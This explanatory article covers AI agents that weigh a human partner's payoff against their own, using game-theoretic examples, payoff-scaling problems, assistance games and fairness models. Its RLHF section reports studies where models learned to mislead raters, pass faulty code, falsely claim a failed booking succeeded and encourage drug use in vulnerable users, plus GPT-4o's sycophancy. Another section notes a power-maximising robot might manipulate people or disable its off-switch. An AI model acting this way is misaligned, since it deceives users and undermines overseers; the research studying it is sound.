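# AI Agents That Weigh a Human Partner's Payoff Against Their Own

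## The weighted objective and what counts as exploitation

An AI agent that deals with a person often has goals that partly match that person's and partly conflict with them. A shop's chatbot, for example, helps a customer find a product, but its operator also wants a sale. One proposal is to have the agent choose whatever action maximises a weighted sum of its own payoff and the person's. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the other parties do. Since at least 2012, computer scientists have tested it on people in tasks such as route advice, and they have mostly recommended it because the agent itself does better that way. Whether it also keeps the agent from exploiting the person is a separate question, which is hard to answer because "exploiting" can mean several things.

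### Payoffs and mixed interests

*Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions* (Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2012) studies a system that recommends a road to a commuter each day. The driver wants a short trip, while the system is designed to cut fuel consumption. They share the goal of a safe arrival. The system has information about the state of every road, but the driver knows only what they have learned from past trips. The driver chooses a road after hearing the recommendation, so neither side controls the outcome alone.

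In game theory, a payoff is a number that measures a player's result. Here, the driver's payoff could be minutes saved and the system's could be fuel saved. A player's best response is the action that earns it the highest payoff given what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which every player is making a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing its action alone.

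The commuter and the app are in a non-zero-sum game, meaning that their payoffs are neither identical nor exact opposites, so both can gain or both can lose. In *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented*, Azaria (2022) criticizes designers for too often assuming either that the two sides share a single goal or that one side's gain is always the other's loss (a zero-sum game). In both cases the designer can ignore the human's goals, because the agent's own payoff already determines them. Real products rarely fit either case. A navigation app may send drivers past a particular spot to collect data there, and a home assistant may nudge its owner towards signing up for something. Azaria also doubts that dealings between people are ever purely cooperative or purely competitive, because even two opponents at a board game usually want to enjoy it. That claim is sweeping, but it is easy to accept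 for commercial software.

### The blended objective

Write u_A for the agent's payoff and u_H for the human's. An agent with a blended objective maximises

U = w · u_A + (1 − w) · u_H

where w, the self-weight, lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − w is the partner weight. Shapira and Azaria (2021), in *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem*, use exactly this formula, with the letter β for w, in an agent named SARL that meets a human on a narrow road. At w = 1 the agent is selfish in the ordinary sense. At w = 0.5 it maximises half the sum of the two payoffs, which leads to the same choices as maximising the plain sum. At w = 0 it serves only the human.

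Between those points the weight works as an exchange rate. The agent will give up as much as (1 − w)/w units of its own payoff to bring the human one more unit: a quarter of a unit at w = 0.8, one unit at w = 0.5, four units at w = 0.2. The same rate governs harm. At w = 0.5 the agent will cost the human ten units whenever it gains eleven by doing so. The formula puts no floor under u_H, and for any w above 0 a large enough gain to the agent outweighs any given loss to the human. (All of this presumes that both payoffs are on a common scale, which for minutes and litres takes some work.)

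Maximising a blend of the two payoffs is mathematically equivalent to playing selfishly in a different game. In that game's payoff table, w · u_A + (1 − w) · u_H replaces the agent's number in each cell, and the human's number stays the same. A selfish player's best response in the new game is the weighted agent's best response in the original. Every standard tool for finding best responses and equilibria therefore still works, and a designer who already has a planning algorithm for a selfish agent can run it on the new payoffs.

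Game theorists have used this device for years under the name of altruistic games. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives each player a perceived cost that mixes the player's own cost with the cost to everyone. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) compares four such formulas. One adds α times the social welfare (here the sum of all payoffs) to each player's own payoff. Another puts a weight of 1 − δ on the player's own payoff and δ on everyone else's, which for two players is the blended objective with w = 1 − δ. Apt and Schäfer prove that the two are equivalent through δ = α/(1 + 2α), but only for δ up to one half. Because the sum includes the player's own payoff, raising α moves the two weights towards equality but never past it. The α formula therefore can't represent an agent with w below 0.5, which weighs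 the human's payoff above its own.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. Its initial definition, for two players, is equivalent to a player's own payoff plus α times the other's. It then switches to logarithms of payoffs to seek fairer results. Dividing the version without logarithms by 1 + α gives a blended objective with w = 1/(1 + α), so an α between 0 and 1 covers only the selfish half of the range, from w = 1 down to w = 0.5.

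A designer can alter only the agent's payoffs, and the human still plays by the original ones. In the altruistic games of Apt and Schäfer and of Xu and colleagues, however, every player has the same degree of altruism. A theorem about uniformly altruistic players may fail when an altruistic agent plays with a selfish human. Chen and colleagues let the degree vary from player to player, so their model covers that pair.

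Psychologists also express these weights as an angle. A person's social value orientation (SVO) is their disposition to weigh others' payoffs against their own, and someone with an SVO angle of θ maximises cos θ times their own payoff plus sin θ times the other's. Since tan θ = (1 − w)/w, an agent with w = 1 is at 0°, one with w = 0.5 is at 45° and one with w = 0 is at 90°. The angle can also be negative, which no w between 0 and 1 can represent. At −45°, an agent values the other's loss as much as an equal gain of its own.

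The idea is much older than AI. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, cite an 1881 footnote in which the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined bargainers who maximise their own utility plus the other party's utility multiplied by a "coefficient of effective sympathy". A coefficient of 1 corresponds to w = 0.5. Edgeworth noted that as the coefficients rise, the range of bargains on which the two might settle narrows towards the utilitarian one, which has the greatest total utility. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, find the same linear form in psychology and economics. In psychology, Sawyer proposed an altruism scale running from antagonism through pure self-interest to concern for others. In economics, Charness and Rabin showed that people tend to raise the collective payoff even when this somewhat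 reduces their own.

### What the weight does in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player defects whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Two selfish players therefore get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

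Now let the agent maximise the blended objective. The thresholds that follow are original arithmetic from the definition and come from no published source.

Suppose the human cooperates. If the agent cooperates too, its blended payoff is 3w + 3(1 − w) = 3. If it defects, its blended payoff is 5w + 0(1 − w) = 5w. The agent therefore cooperates only if w is below 0.6.

Suppose instead that the human defects. Cooperating gives the agent 0w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 5w, and defecting gives it 1. The agent cooperates if w is below 0.8.

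Between the two thresholds, for example at w = 0.7, the agent defects on a human who cooperates and cooperates with one who defects. This teaches users a bad lesson, that they do better by exploiting the agent than by trusting it. Defecting on a cooperator gains the agent 2 and lowers the human's payoff by 3. Defecting on a defector gains the agent only 1 and lowers the human's payoff by 4, because the human would otherwise have collected 5. The blended objective depends only on outcomes and has no term for how the partner behaved, so the agent favors the defector, who has more to lose.

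The pattern does not hold in every Prisoner's Dilemma. The four payoffs are T (defecting on a cooperator), R (mutual cooperation), P (mutual defection) and S (cooperating with a defector). The threshold against a cooperator is (R − S)/(T − S), and the threshold against a defector is (T − P)/(T − S). The perverse band appears whenever T + S is larger than R + P, as with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −1, the two thresholds swap values, and an agent with w = 0.7 cooperates with cooperators and defects on defectors. A designer who fixes w without looking at the payoffs cannot know which of these two ways the agent will behave.

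Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level provides a check on the 0.6. It is the smallest α at which the best joint outcome becomes a Nash equilibrium. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the level is 2, which converts to δ = 0.4 and w = 0.6. But the measure assumes that both players are altruistic, in which case mutual cooperation is stable once both players' w is low enough. If only the agent gives weight to the other's payoff, the human still earns more by defecting, whatever the agent does. In a single round, a human who works this out will exploit any agent with w below 0.8, collecting 5 and leaving it with 0.

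### Worse off than what?

An agent exploits its partner when it raises its own payoff by leaving the partner's payoff below some benchmark. Applying this definition requires a specific benchmark, and the choice of benchmark can change whether an agent counts as exploitative.

The no-agent baseline is the payoff the human would get without the agent. For the commuter, this is the trip they would have taken without advice. An agent that leaves people worse off than this baseline clearly harms them, and few would object to calling that exploitation. But an agent with far better information than its partner can easily meet the baseline and still keep nearly all the gains for itself.

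The best-for-partner benchmark is much more demanding: it is what the human would get from an agent that served only the human, with w = 0. Where interests conflict, an agent that gives its own payoff any real influence will eventually leave the human below this benchmark, so adopting it in effect rules out agents with goals of their own.

The partner's share of the joint gain falls between these two. It is the fraction of both parties' total gain that goes to the human, with gains measured from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't cooperate. Using it requires a further judgement about which fraction is fair.

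This example uses invented numbers to show how much the three can differ. Suppose a navigation app can recommend one of four roads, and the driver follows the recommendation. If the driver makes their usual trip without the app, both the app and the driver get a payoff of 0.

| Road | Driver's payoff | App's payoff | Values of w that lead to it | Driver's shortfall from best-for-partner | Driver's share of joint gain |
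|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressway | 10 | 1 | below 0.375 | 0 | 91% |
| Ring road | 7 | 6 | 0.375 to 0.556 | 3 | 54% |
| Back road | 2 | 10 | 0.556 to 0.667 | 8 | 17% |
| Detour | −2 | 12 | above 0.667 | 12 | none: the driver loses |

An app with w = 0.6 recommends the back road. Its operator could truthfully advertise that the driver is better off with the app than without it, even though the app takes five sixths of the joint gain. This is not exploitation by the no-agent baseline, but it is a great deal of exploitation by the best-for-partner benchmark. The app counts as exploitative by all three standards only when w is above 0.667.

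The table also shows that the weight is a poor predictor of how the agent treats the human. Moving w from 0.55 to 0.57 cuts the driver's payoff from 7 to 2, while moving it from 0.40 to 0.55 changes nothing. However, lowering w never lowers the human's payoff as long as the human does not change their behaviour in response. If a lower w led the agent to an option that was worse for the human, that option would have to be better for the agent, and the agent would already have picked it at the higher w. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, asserts a similar rule for two agents who each put some weight on the other's payoff, but leaves the proof for later.

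Since an agent's weights don't always match the outcomes they produce, it makes sense to measure outcomes directly. Baumann mentions the alternative of describing how cooperative an agent is by its partner's expected reward, relative to what the partner would get under pure cooperation or pure defection. This resembles the best-for-partner benchmark, but Baumann defines full cooperation as giving equal weight to both sides, so the ring road would get the top score even though the driver could have had 10.

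In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) come closer to the share benchmark. They study a learner that tries to raise the total payoff when the two players' payoffs are close, and to narrow the gap when they are not. The gap rule protects the learner from exploitation by its opponent, whereas the worry about AI agents is that they will exploit their human partners, but the same standard could protect either side. However, the standard compares only final payoffs and ignores where each party started. Two parties with very unequal disagreement points can split the joint gain evenly and still end up with very different payoffs.

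Game tables seldom contain all the information these tests require. The Prisoner's Dilemma above, for example, doesn't show what the human would get by avoiding the agent. A human who cooperates with an agent with w = 0.7 gets 0. If the disagreement point is mutual defection, which would have given the human 1, the human has a complaint. But if avoiding the agent would have given the human −5, the human is better off for having met it.

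### Why the agent counts the human's payoff

Two agents can have the same w for different reasons. One may weight the human's payoff instrumentally, because doing so raises its own return, while the other weights that payoff intrinsically, whether or not it gains from doing so.

The best-known agents of this type weight the human's payoff instrumentally. Shapira and Azaria write that SARL "is still selfish" and considers the human's outcome only as a way to improve its own. Azaria and colleagues choose the weight w for SAP, their route adviser, by searching for the value that minimises the system's own expected costs. Such an agent optimises a blend of the two payoffs in each round, but its designer chose w to serve u_A alone. With intrinsic weighting, w serves no further objective, so it stays the same even when a higher self-weight would increase u_A.

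An observer could not tell the two apart from an ordinary week of recommendations, because the same w leads to the same choices, but the difference shows when circumstances change. Azaria gives two main reasons for a selfish agent to put weight on the human's payoff. First, the agent's human model, its learned or assumed prediction of what the person will do, contains errors, and people tend to depart from the prediction in ways that benefit themselves. Second, a person who is treated well may return the favour.

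Both reasons can stop applying. Azaria says that a more accurate human model allows the agent to be more selfish, so on this account better prediction leaves the partner less protected. And a driver who is on their last trip with the app, or who has no other app to turn to, has few favours to return or withhold. If either change moves the best instrumental weight from 0.5 to 0.7, the driver in the table takes the detour instead of the ring road. The designer has broken no promise, because instrumental weighting commits them to considering the partner's payoff only while doing so serves the agent's own.

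Intrinsic weighting removes that danger, but it doesn't make the weight a good one. An app with an intrinsic w of 0.7 still sends the driver on the detour.

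## Measuring the human's payoff and putting both payoffs on one scale

A self-weight of 0.5 gives both parties equal concern only if one unit of the agent's payoff matters as much as one unit of the human's. Suppose a shopping agent has w = 0.5 and counts both payoffs in dollars. If a programmer restates the customer's payoff in cents and leaves the agent's in dollars, the customer's dollar carries 100 times the weight of the agent's. The effective self-weight falls from 1/2 to 1/101, and the agent will give up almost $100 to bring the customer $1. Restating only the agent's payoff in cents would instead raise the effective self-weight to 100/101.

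Multiplying the human's payoff by k turns a self-weight of w into w/(w + (1 − w)k), so the weight has no meaning until someone fixes the size of the units. Adding a constant to either payoff doesn't change the agent's choice, because it changes every option's score by the same amount.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a weighted sum. His theorem concerns lotteries, options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. He also assumed that the overall ranking, made on behalf of everybody, works the same way and treats two lotteries as equal whenever every person does. He proved that the overall value must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant that affects no choice.

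The overall ranking rates two lotteries equally whenever both parties are indifferent between them, so the value of a lottery can depend only on the two parties' expected utilities. In the navigation app example from the previous section, a coin toss between the expressway (10 for the driver, 1 for the app) and the back road (2 for the driver, 10 for the app) gives the driver 6 and the app 5.5 on average. The overall value of the toss must lie halfway between the overall values of the two roads. A function that meets this condition for every such toss has no curvature, so it must have the form a · u_A + b · u_H + c.

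The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's assumptions in 1967. He argued that when only one person can have something, tossing a coin for it can be fairer than giving it to one person outright, a preference the assumptions rule out. The theorem also requires both parties to agree on the probabilities, but an app with live traffic data will often assign different probabilities than a driver who has none.

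Even someone who accepts this whole argument still doesn't know which weights to use. A person's choices among lotteries fix their utility only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Multiplying the driver's utilities by 100 and dividing their weight by 100 leaves every recommendation unchanged. Choices alone therefore can't show whether one unit of the driver's utility is larger or smaller than one unit of somebody else's. Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons by imagining themselves in each other's place, with an equal chance of being anyone. This is already hard between two people, and it is not clear how it would work when one side is a fuel-saving target rather than a person.

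### Rules for rescaling

In practice, designers rescale both payoffs by some rule before applying the weight w. One rule divides each party's payoff by its range, the difference between its best and worst option. This treats going from worst to best as equally important to both parties, even when one is a customer who might lose their savings and the other is an operator choosing between two banner adverts.

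Another rule divides each payoff by its average, as the route adviser SAP does with costs. This assumes that a typical cost matters equally to each side, and it works only for measures with a natural zero, such as minutes or litres, and not for satisfaction scores. A designer could also convert both payoffs to money by asking what each party would pay. This treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, so richer users count for more.

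The table applies w = 0.5 to the four roads from the previous section after different kinds of rescaling. The arithmetic is original to this example.

| Rescaling before w = 0.5 is applied | Effective w on the original payoffs | Road recommended | Driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Ring road | 7 |
| Divide by range | 0.52 | Ring road | 7 |
| Divide by range, with a fifth road worth −15 to the driver and 1 to the app | 0.69 | Detour | −2 |
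| Divide by average | 0.37 | Expressway | 10 |
| Divide by average, after adding 10 to each of the driver's payoffs | 0.66 | Back road | 2 |

The same nominal weight leads to all four roads. The fifth road is the most worrying case. Neither party would want to take it, but including it widens the driver's payoff range from 12 to 25, which makes every other difference in the driver's payoff count for less. The driver ends up on the detour, worse off than with no agent. An operator who controls the list of options could deliberately add a terrible one and still truthfully claim to weight both parties equally.

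### Fixed payoffs, inferred payoffs and stated payoffs

Everything so far assumes that the human's payoff is known. That can be true in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoff, but designers elsewhere aren't given a formula for it. In a shopping task in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the participant needs a product with a particular feature. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable item scores −1. A suitable item scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price the participant paid. This is the safest of the four measures discussed here because the agent can't alter the formula, but the agent can still take money or time from the participant that the formula doesn't count. An unsuitable television scores −1 whatever its price, and the participant's time doesn't affect the score.

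Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's payoffs from behaviour by searching for payoffs that would make the behaviour sensible. A common version assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β · payoff), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, we can infer only the product of β and the payoff difference from the person's choices. For example, if a driver takes the better of two roads 73% of the time, that fits β = 1 and a payoff difference of 1 as well as it fits β = 0.1 and a difference of 10. The second pair would describe a driver who cares a great deal but often misreads the signs.

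This brings the units problem back in a worse form. An agent that assumes β = 1 for the confused driver records only a tenth of what is at stake for them, so its self-weight of 0.5 is effectively 0.91. On the four roads above, it sends the driver on the detour. The people who make the most mistakes therefore get the least weight, although nobody intended this.

Consistent mistakes are worse because more data doesn't remove them. A commuter who has never discovered a shortcut behaves like one who dislikes it, so an app that benefits from keeping the shortcut clear can use the commuter's habits to justify not suggesting it. Azaria objects more generally that this method bases the entire human model on observed actions, although the purpose of estimating the person's goals was to avoid relying on actions alone.

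Behaviour also mixes what people want for themselves with what they want for others. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that even an observer who knows how altruistic everyone is can't determine their individual rewards by watching a single group. They propose watching each person in at least two groups whose other members behave differently enough. The observer can then discard any candidate reward that explains the person's behaviour in one group but not in the other. Under their assumptions, this recovers each person's rewards up to an additive constant, and in the best case it takes only one extra person and three groups.

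They also find that agents built to be altruistic can act against the people they should help if the estimates they rely on mix the two motives. The remedy suits a workplace or an online game better than a consumer app, which usually records only its user's interactions with the app itself.

The agent could ask people what they want, but Azaria notes that they may not fully know, may not wish to disclose it, or may misstate it to get better treatment. He prefers short survey questions and asking people why they took particular actions. Rescaling by range would correct for a user who inflates every number, but not for one who gives a false ranking. Honest answers also carry a risk, because a selfish app could exploit them. If a driver admits that they would put up with a 40-minute trip, the app could impose one that long.

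### Ratings, and models trained to earn them

Commercial assistants can easily collect ratings from every conversation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce responses that people rate highly. A model trained only on its user's ratings is formally an agent with w = 0, with the rating standing in for u_H. It would serve the user perfectly if the rating equalled the user's payoff. But the model's own words affect the rating, so it can raise the rating without raising the payoff.

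To test how much this matters, Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a shopping assistant on feedback from a simulated customer, played by a larger language model. The simulated customer gave feedback on one version right after the conversation, and on the other only after seeing how the purchase turned out. Then 200 people shopped with one version or the other. Right after the conversation, they were about equally satisfied, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-feedback version and 3.69 for the hindsight version.

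Customers of the immediate-feedback version scored −0.16 on average, less than the 0 they would have got by buying nothing, while customers of the hindsight version averaged 0.43. The regret rate was 64% with the immediate-feedback version and 23% with the hindsight version. Training on immediate feedback had encouraged the model to make false claims, such as telling a customer that a television had the 8K resolution they needed.

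Hindsight helps because the assistant can change what a customer expects from a purchase but can't change the simulated outcome. It works well when there is a fact to check, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. For much of the advice people seek, no such fact exists, or it doesn't emerge for years.

Raters with expertise and a financial reason to be right also get fooled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people to judge whether a model's answers were correct, with a bonus for accuracy. The judges had three minutes for questions about a long passage and ten minutes for computer programs. RLHF raised the share of answers they approved by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In one set-up, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to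 65.1% after the training. The models got better at selecting or inventing evidence for wrong answers, and at writing faulty programs that passed the judges' simple tests. More time would presumably have helped the judges, but few users spend even three minutes checking an answer.

The harm can also fall on a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model learned to claim that a flight booking had succeeded after the booking tool had failed. In another, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. It learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful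 behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the behaviour in the therapy setting. Having another model filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change. The study shows that an agent can treat the average user well and still exploit a few. It can't show how common users who are easy to game are, because language models played all the users and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them that way.

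A milder version reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and found that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery down. In any weighted sum, a new term dilutes the existing ones unless someone resets the weights. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI was therefore judging the model by the same kind of approval that had helped cause the flattery. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

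Users may penalise an assistant for being right. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. On a test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version, which had no special instructions, 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. In two studies with 200 and 198 people, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and rated the ordinary and flattering versions about the same. The participants were discussing policy opinions and drafting emails, so they mostly had no chance to see the factual errors, as is usual for people rating an assistant.

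*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. The study used three large collections of human choices between responses to measure how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response to the less agreeable one. The gaps were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in one collection and slightly disfavoured it in another.

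So people don't simply reward flattery, and the instructions and choice of raters matter a lot. But a weak average bias isn't very reassuring if training can teach an agent to identify the 2% of users for whom the bias is strong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. An agent would need this kind of information to target people.

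### Assistance games

Treating the rating as evidence about the payoff, instead of as the payoff itself, removes some of the incentive to manipulate it. This is the idea behind assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot share a single payoff function, the human's, but only the human knows it. The robot must infer it from the human's actions while trying to maximise it. In the terms used here, the robot has w = 0 and an uncertain u_H. With a single human, it makes no trade-offs between parties, so the units of u_H no longer matter.

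Such a robot has a reason to measure the human's payoff well, but a blended objective can remove it. For example, an app might think its driver is equally likely to be in a hurry or on holiday (the numbers are again invented). A hurried driver gets 10 from the motorway and 0 from the scenic road, while a holidaymaker gets 0 from the motorway and 8 from the scenic road. With w = 0, guessing yields at most 5 on average, while asking yields 8 (9 minus an assumed 1 for the annoyance), so the app asks.

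If the app has w = 0.5 and gets a payoff of 12 whenever the driver passes an advertiser on the scenic road, the scenic road scores 6 and the motorway 5, even for a hurried driver. The app doesn't ask the driver because it would recommend the scenic road whatever the answer.

A robot in an assistance game gains nothing by extracting false praise, as long as its model of the human correctly describes how praise arises. If the model doesn't distinguish coaxed praise from sincere praise, the robot again has an incentive to extract it.

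The guarantee also covers only the robot's own human. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, describe two humans, each with an AI assistant that can make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each of two types. Each human has their own θ, and values the first type at θ per vaccine and the second at 1 − θ. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the other human withholds honest feedback, and has a reason to do so because that feedback determines what the other assistant will make.

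The proposed shared value prior has agents assume that all humans want similar things. In the vaccine game, this means assuming that the two humans' values of θ differ by less than 1/18. The threshold is 1/18 because a batch of 90 of the preferred type beats the mixed batch, worth 50, only if the human values that type at more than 5/9. If the two humans prefer different types, one θ is above 1/2 and the other below, so a gap of less than 1/18 keeps both between 4/9 and 5/9, where the mixed batch is better. The first assistant can therefore use the other human's honest answer to infer what its own human would want, and a threat would destroy that information.

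The protection lasts only as long as the agent has something to learn. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected that an agent will eventually resolve its uncertainty and then start manipulating, and that a temporary benefit is a weak reason to make an assumption that may be false. In reply, Ward (2022) agreed with the worry about false assumptions and was unsure whether he endorsed the prior. The assumption is most likely to be false for people with unusual preferences, whom the agent would then misread.

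In a longer account of the work, Ward shows that a person's behaviour carries no information about their preferences if a manipulator can make them behave in any way and doesn't care who behaves in which way. The same is true if no manipulation takes place but an observer can't rule it out.

### Valuing human power instead of inferred goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a robot that estimates how many different goals each person could reach, given what that person knows and how well they make decisions, and tries to increase that number. The robot forms no belief about anyone's actual goals.

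For each possible goal g, let V(g) be the probability that the person achieves it if they try. Their power in bits is log₂ of the sum of V(g)² over all goals. (The exponent is adjustable, and Heitzig and Potham use 2 in their experiment.) Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone with four possible goals but only an even chance of achieving whichever they choose has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits, because goals count for less when they are less reliably achievable. The rule for combining people puts most weight on those with the least power. No gain to a person who already has at least one bit can compensate for taking another person's last either-or choice.

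A test of the idea used a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a human from their destination. The robot, which did not know the destination, learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. No real people took part, and a grid with one door offers few ways for the measure to go wrong.

The proposal removes the rating that an agent could inflate, and it offers a way to put both payoffs on one scale. Every V(g) is a probability between 0 and 1, so having more intense desires doesn't give anyone a larger share. But this assumes that reaching any goal counts the same for everyone. In the grid, a person's ability to reach the square they need therefore counts no more than their ability to reach one they will never visit.

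Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might still manipulate people by misleading them about one another's behaviour where false beliefs would help them reach more goals. They also acknowledge that it might disable a button that would destroy it, because people are more powerful with its help. They warn that errors in training could give the robot a false picture of the world that makes it overestimate how much power people have. Their robot has no payoff of its own, so anyone who wanted to include human power in a blended objective would still have to decide how much of the agent's payoff one bit of human power is worth.

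## Choosing between a weighted sum and other objectives

A weighted sum can give one party everything even when both payoffs are on a scale that everyone accepts. Suppose an agent has 10 units of something to divide with a human. It keeps x units and the human gets 10 − x. (Results for this example are original arithmetic, except where a source is named.) If each party's payoff equals its share, the blended objective is

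w · x + (1 − w)(10 − x) = 10(1 − w) + (2w − 1) · x

When w is above 0.5, every extra unit for the agent raises the weighted sum, so the agent keeps all 10. Setting w = 0.6 therefore produces a 100:0 split, not the roughly 60:40 split a designer might hope for. When w is below 0.5, the agent gives all 10 to the human. At exactly 0.5, every split scores the same.

The agent has more reason to share when extra units matter less to a party that already has many. Suppose the two parties split 10 units, each party's payoff is the square root of its share, and the agent puts weight w on its own payoff and 1 − w on the human's. The agent's best choice is then to take x = 10w²/(w² + (1 − w)²) units. At w = 0.6 it takes about 6.9 units and leaves the human 3.1. At w = 0.8 it takes about 9.4.

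This moderation comes from the curve in the payoffs, and a company's payoff may be nearly linear. A business with millions of customers values its last dollar of the day about as much as its first. If the agent's payoff is x and the human's is a square root, an agent with w = 0.6 leaves the human about 0.1 units.

### Outcomes that no weight can select

Now suppose that dividing the 10 units wastes one of them, so either party can have all 10 or the two can share 9. An even split gives each party 4.5 and is efficient, because no other option gives one party more without giving the other less. But the weighted sum for an even split is 4.5 for every value of w, while giving all 10 units to the party with the larger weight scores at least 5. An agent that maximizes the weighted sum will therefore never split evenly, or share the 9 units in any other way, whatever the value of w.

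Each option can be plotted as a point, with the agent's payoff on one axis and the human's on the other. Maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line, whose slope is set by w, outwards across the plot until it touches the last point. The line can reach points on an outward bulge, but never a point in a dent. A set with no dents or gaps is called convex, which means that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members.

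A defender of the weighted sum can reply that the parties should toss a coin for all 10 units. Each then expects 5 units, more than the 4.5 from the even split, so the even split is no longer efficient once coin tosses are allowed. This works well for parties who meet often and can take turns, but in a single meeting one of them gets nothing. The agent also has no reason to toss the coin unless w is exactly 0.5, because at any other weight it prefers one of the two results.

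### Weights that depend on who is ahead

Economists who wanted to explain why people share have tried letting the weight change with the outcome. The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed in 1999 that some people dislike inequality in either direction. Written for an agent, their formula is

U = u_A − α · max(u_H − u_A, 0) − β · max(u_A − u_H, 0)

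where α measures how much the agent minds being behind and β how much it minds being ahead. Rearranging the terms gives a weighted sum with two different weights. While the agent is ahead, w = 1 − β. While it is behind, w = 1 + α, which makes the partner weight negative.

When dividing 10 units, the agent splits them evenly if β is above 0.5 and keeps everything if β is below 0.5. But Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment in which one person divided some money and the other had no say. About 20% gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt accept that such results refute the formula's prediction, and suggest making the penalty for being ahead nonlinear.

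A poor fit to human behaviour matters less for an artificial agent, which doesn't have to act like a human. The negative weight on the partner's payoff is a more serious problem. An agent with α = 1 is willing to give up one unit to take two away from a human who is ahead of it. If it can choose between 4 for itself and 8 for the human, or 3 for itself and 4 for the human, it picks the second, which destroys five units in total. A designer can avoid this by setting α to 0 and keeping only β.

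The same dislike of being behind can protect people. If the human can reject the agent's proposed split and leave both with nothing, a person with α = 1 rejects any offer below a third of the total. Fehr and Schmidt assume a population in which 30% have α = 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4, chosen to match experiments of this kind. With that population, even a completely selfish proposer does best by offering a third.

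But this protection holds only if the agent needs this particular person's consent. When several people compete to accept one offer, a single person who doesn't mind ending up with less is enough to drive the offer to zero. In an experiment with five competing responders, 71% of players were accepting zero by the final round.

In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), Charness and Rabin used 29 small games with 467 participants to test whether people pay to lower others' payoffs. Few participants gave up money to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's payoff, and only a minority lowered it even when doing so was free. About half accepted a small loss to give the other person a larger gain, even though this increased inequality.

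Charness and Rabin's model gives the other person a weight of ρ when the decision-maker is ahead and σ when behind. A third parameter lowers both weights if the other person has behaved badly. Fehr and Schmidt's formula corresponds to a positive ρ and a negative σ. Charness and Rabin favour positive values for both, with ρ larger than σ, although they estimate that σ is close to zero. They concede that positive weights can't explain why people reject unfair offers, and they don't claim to have disproved Fehr and Schmidt's theory.

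An agent with ρ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1 splits the 10 units evenly, and in the choice above it leaves the human's 8 unchanged. Its weakness is that it has to know whose payoff is higher, so adding a constant to one payoff can change its choice, which doesn't happen with a weighted sum.

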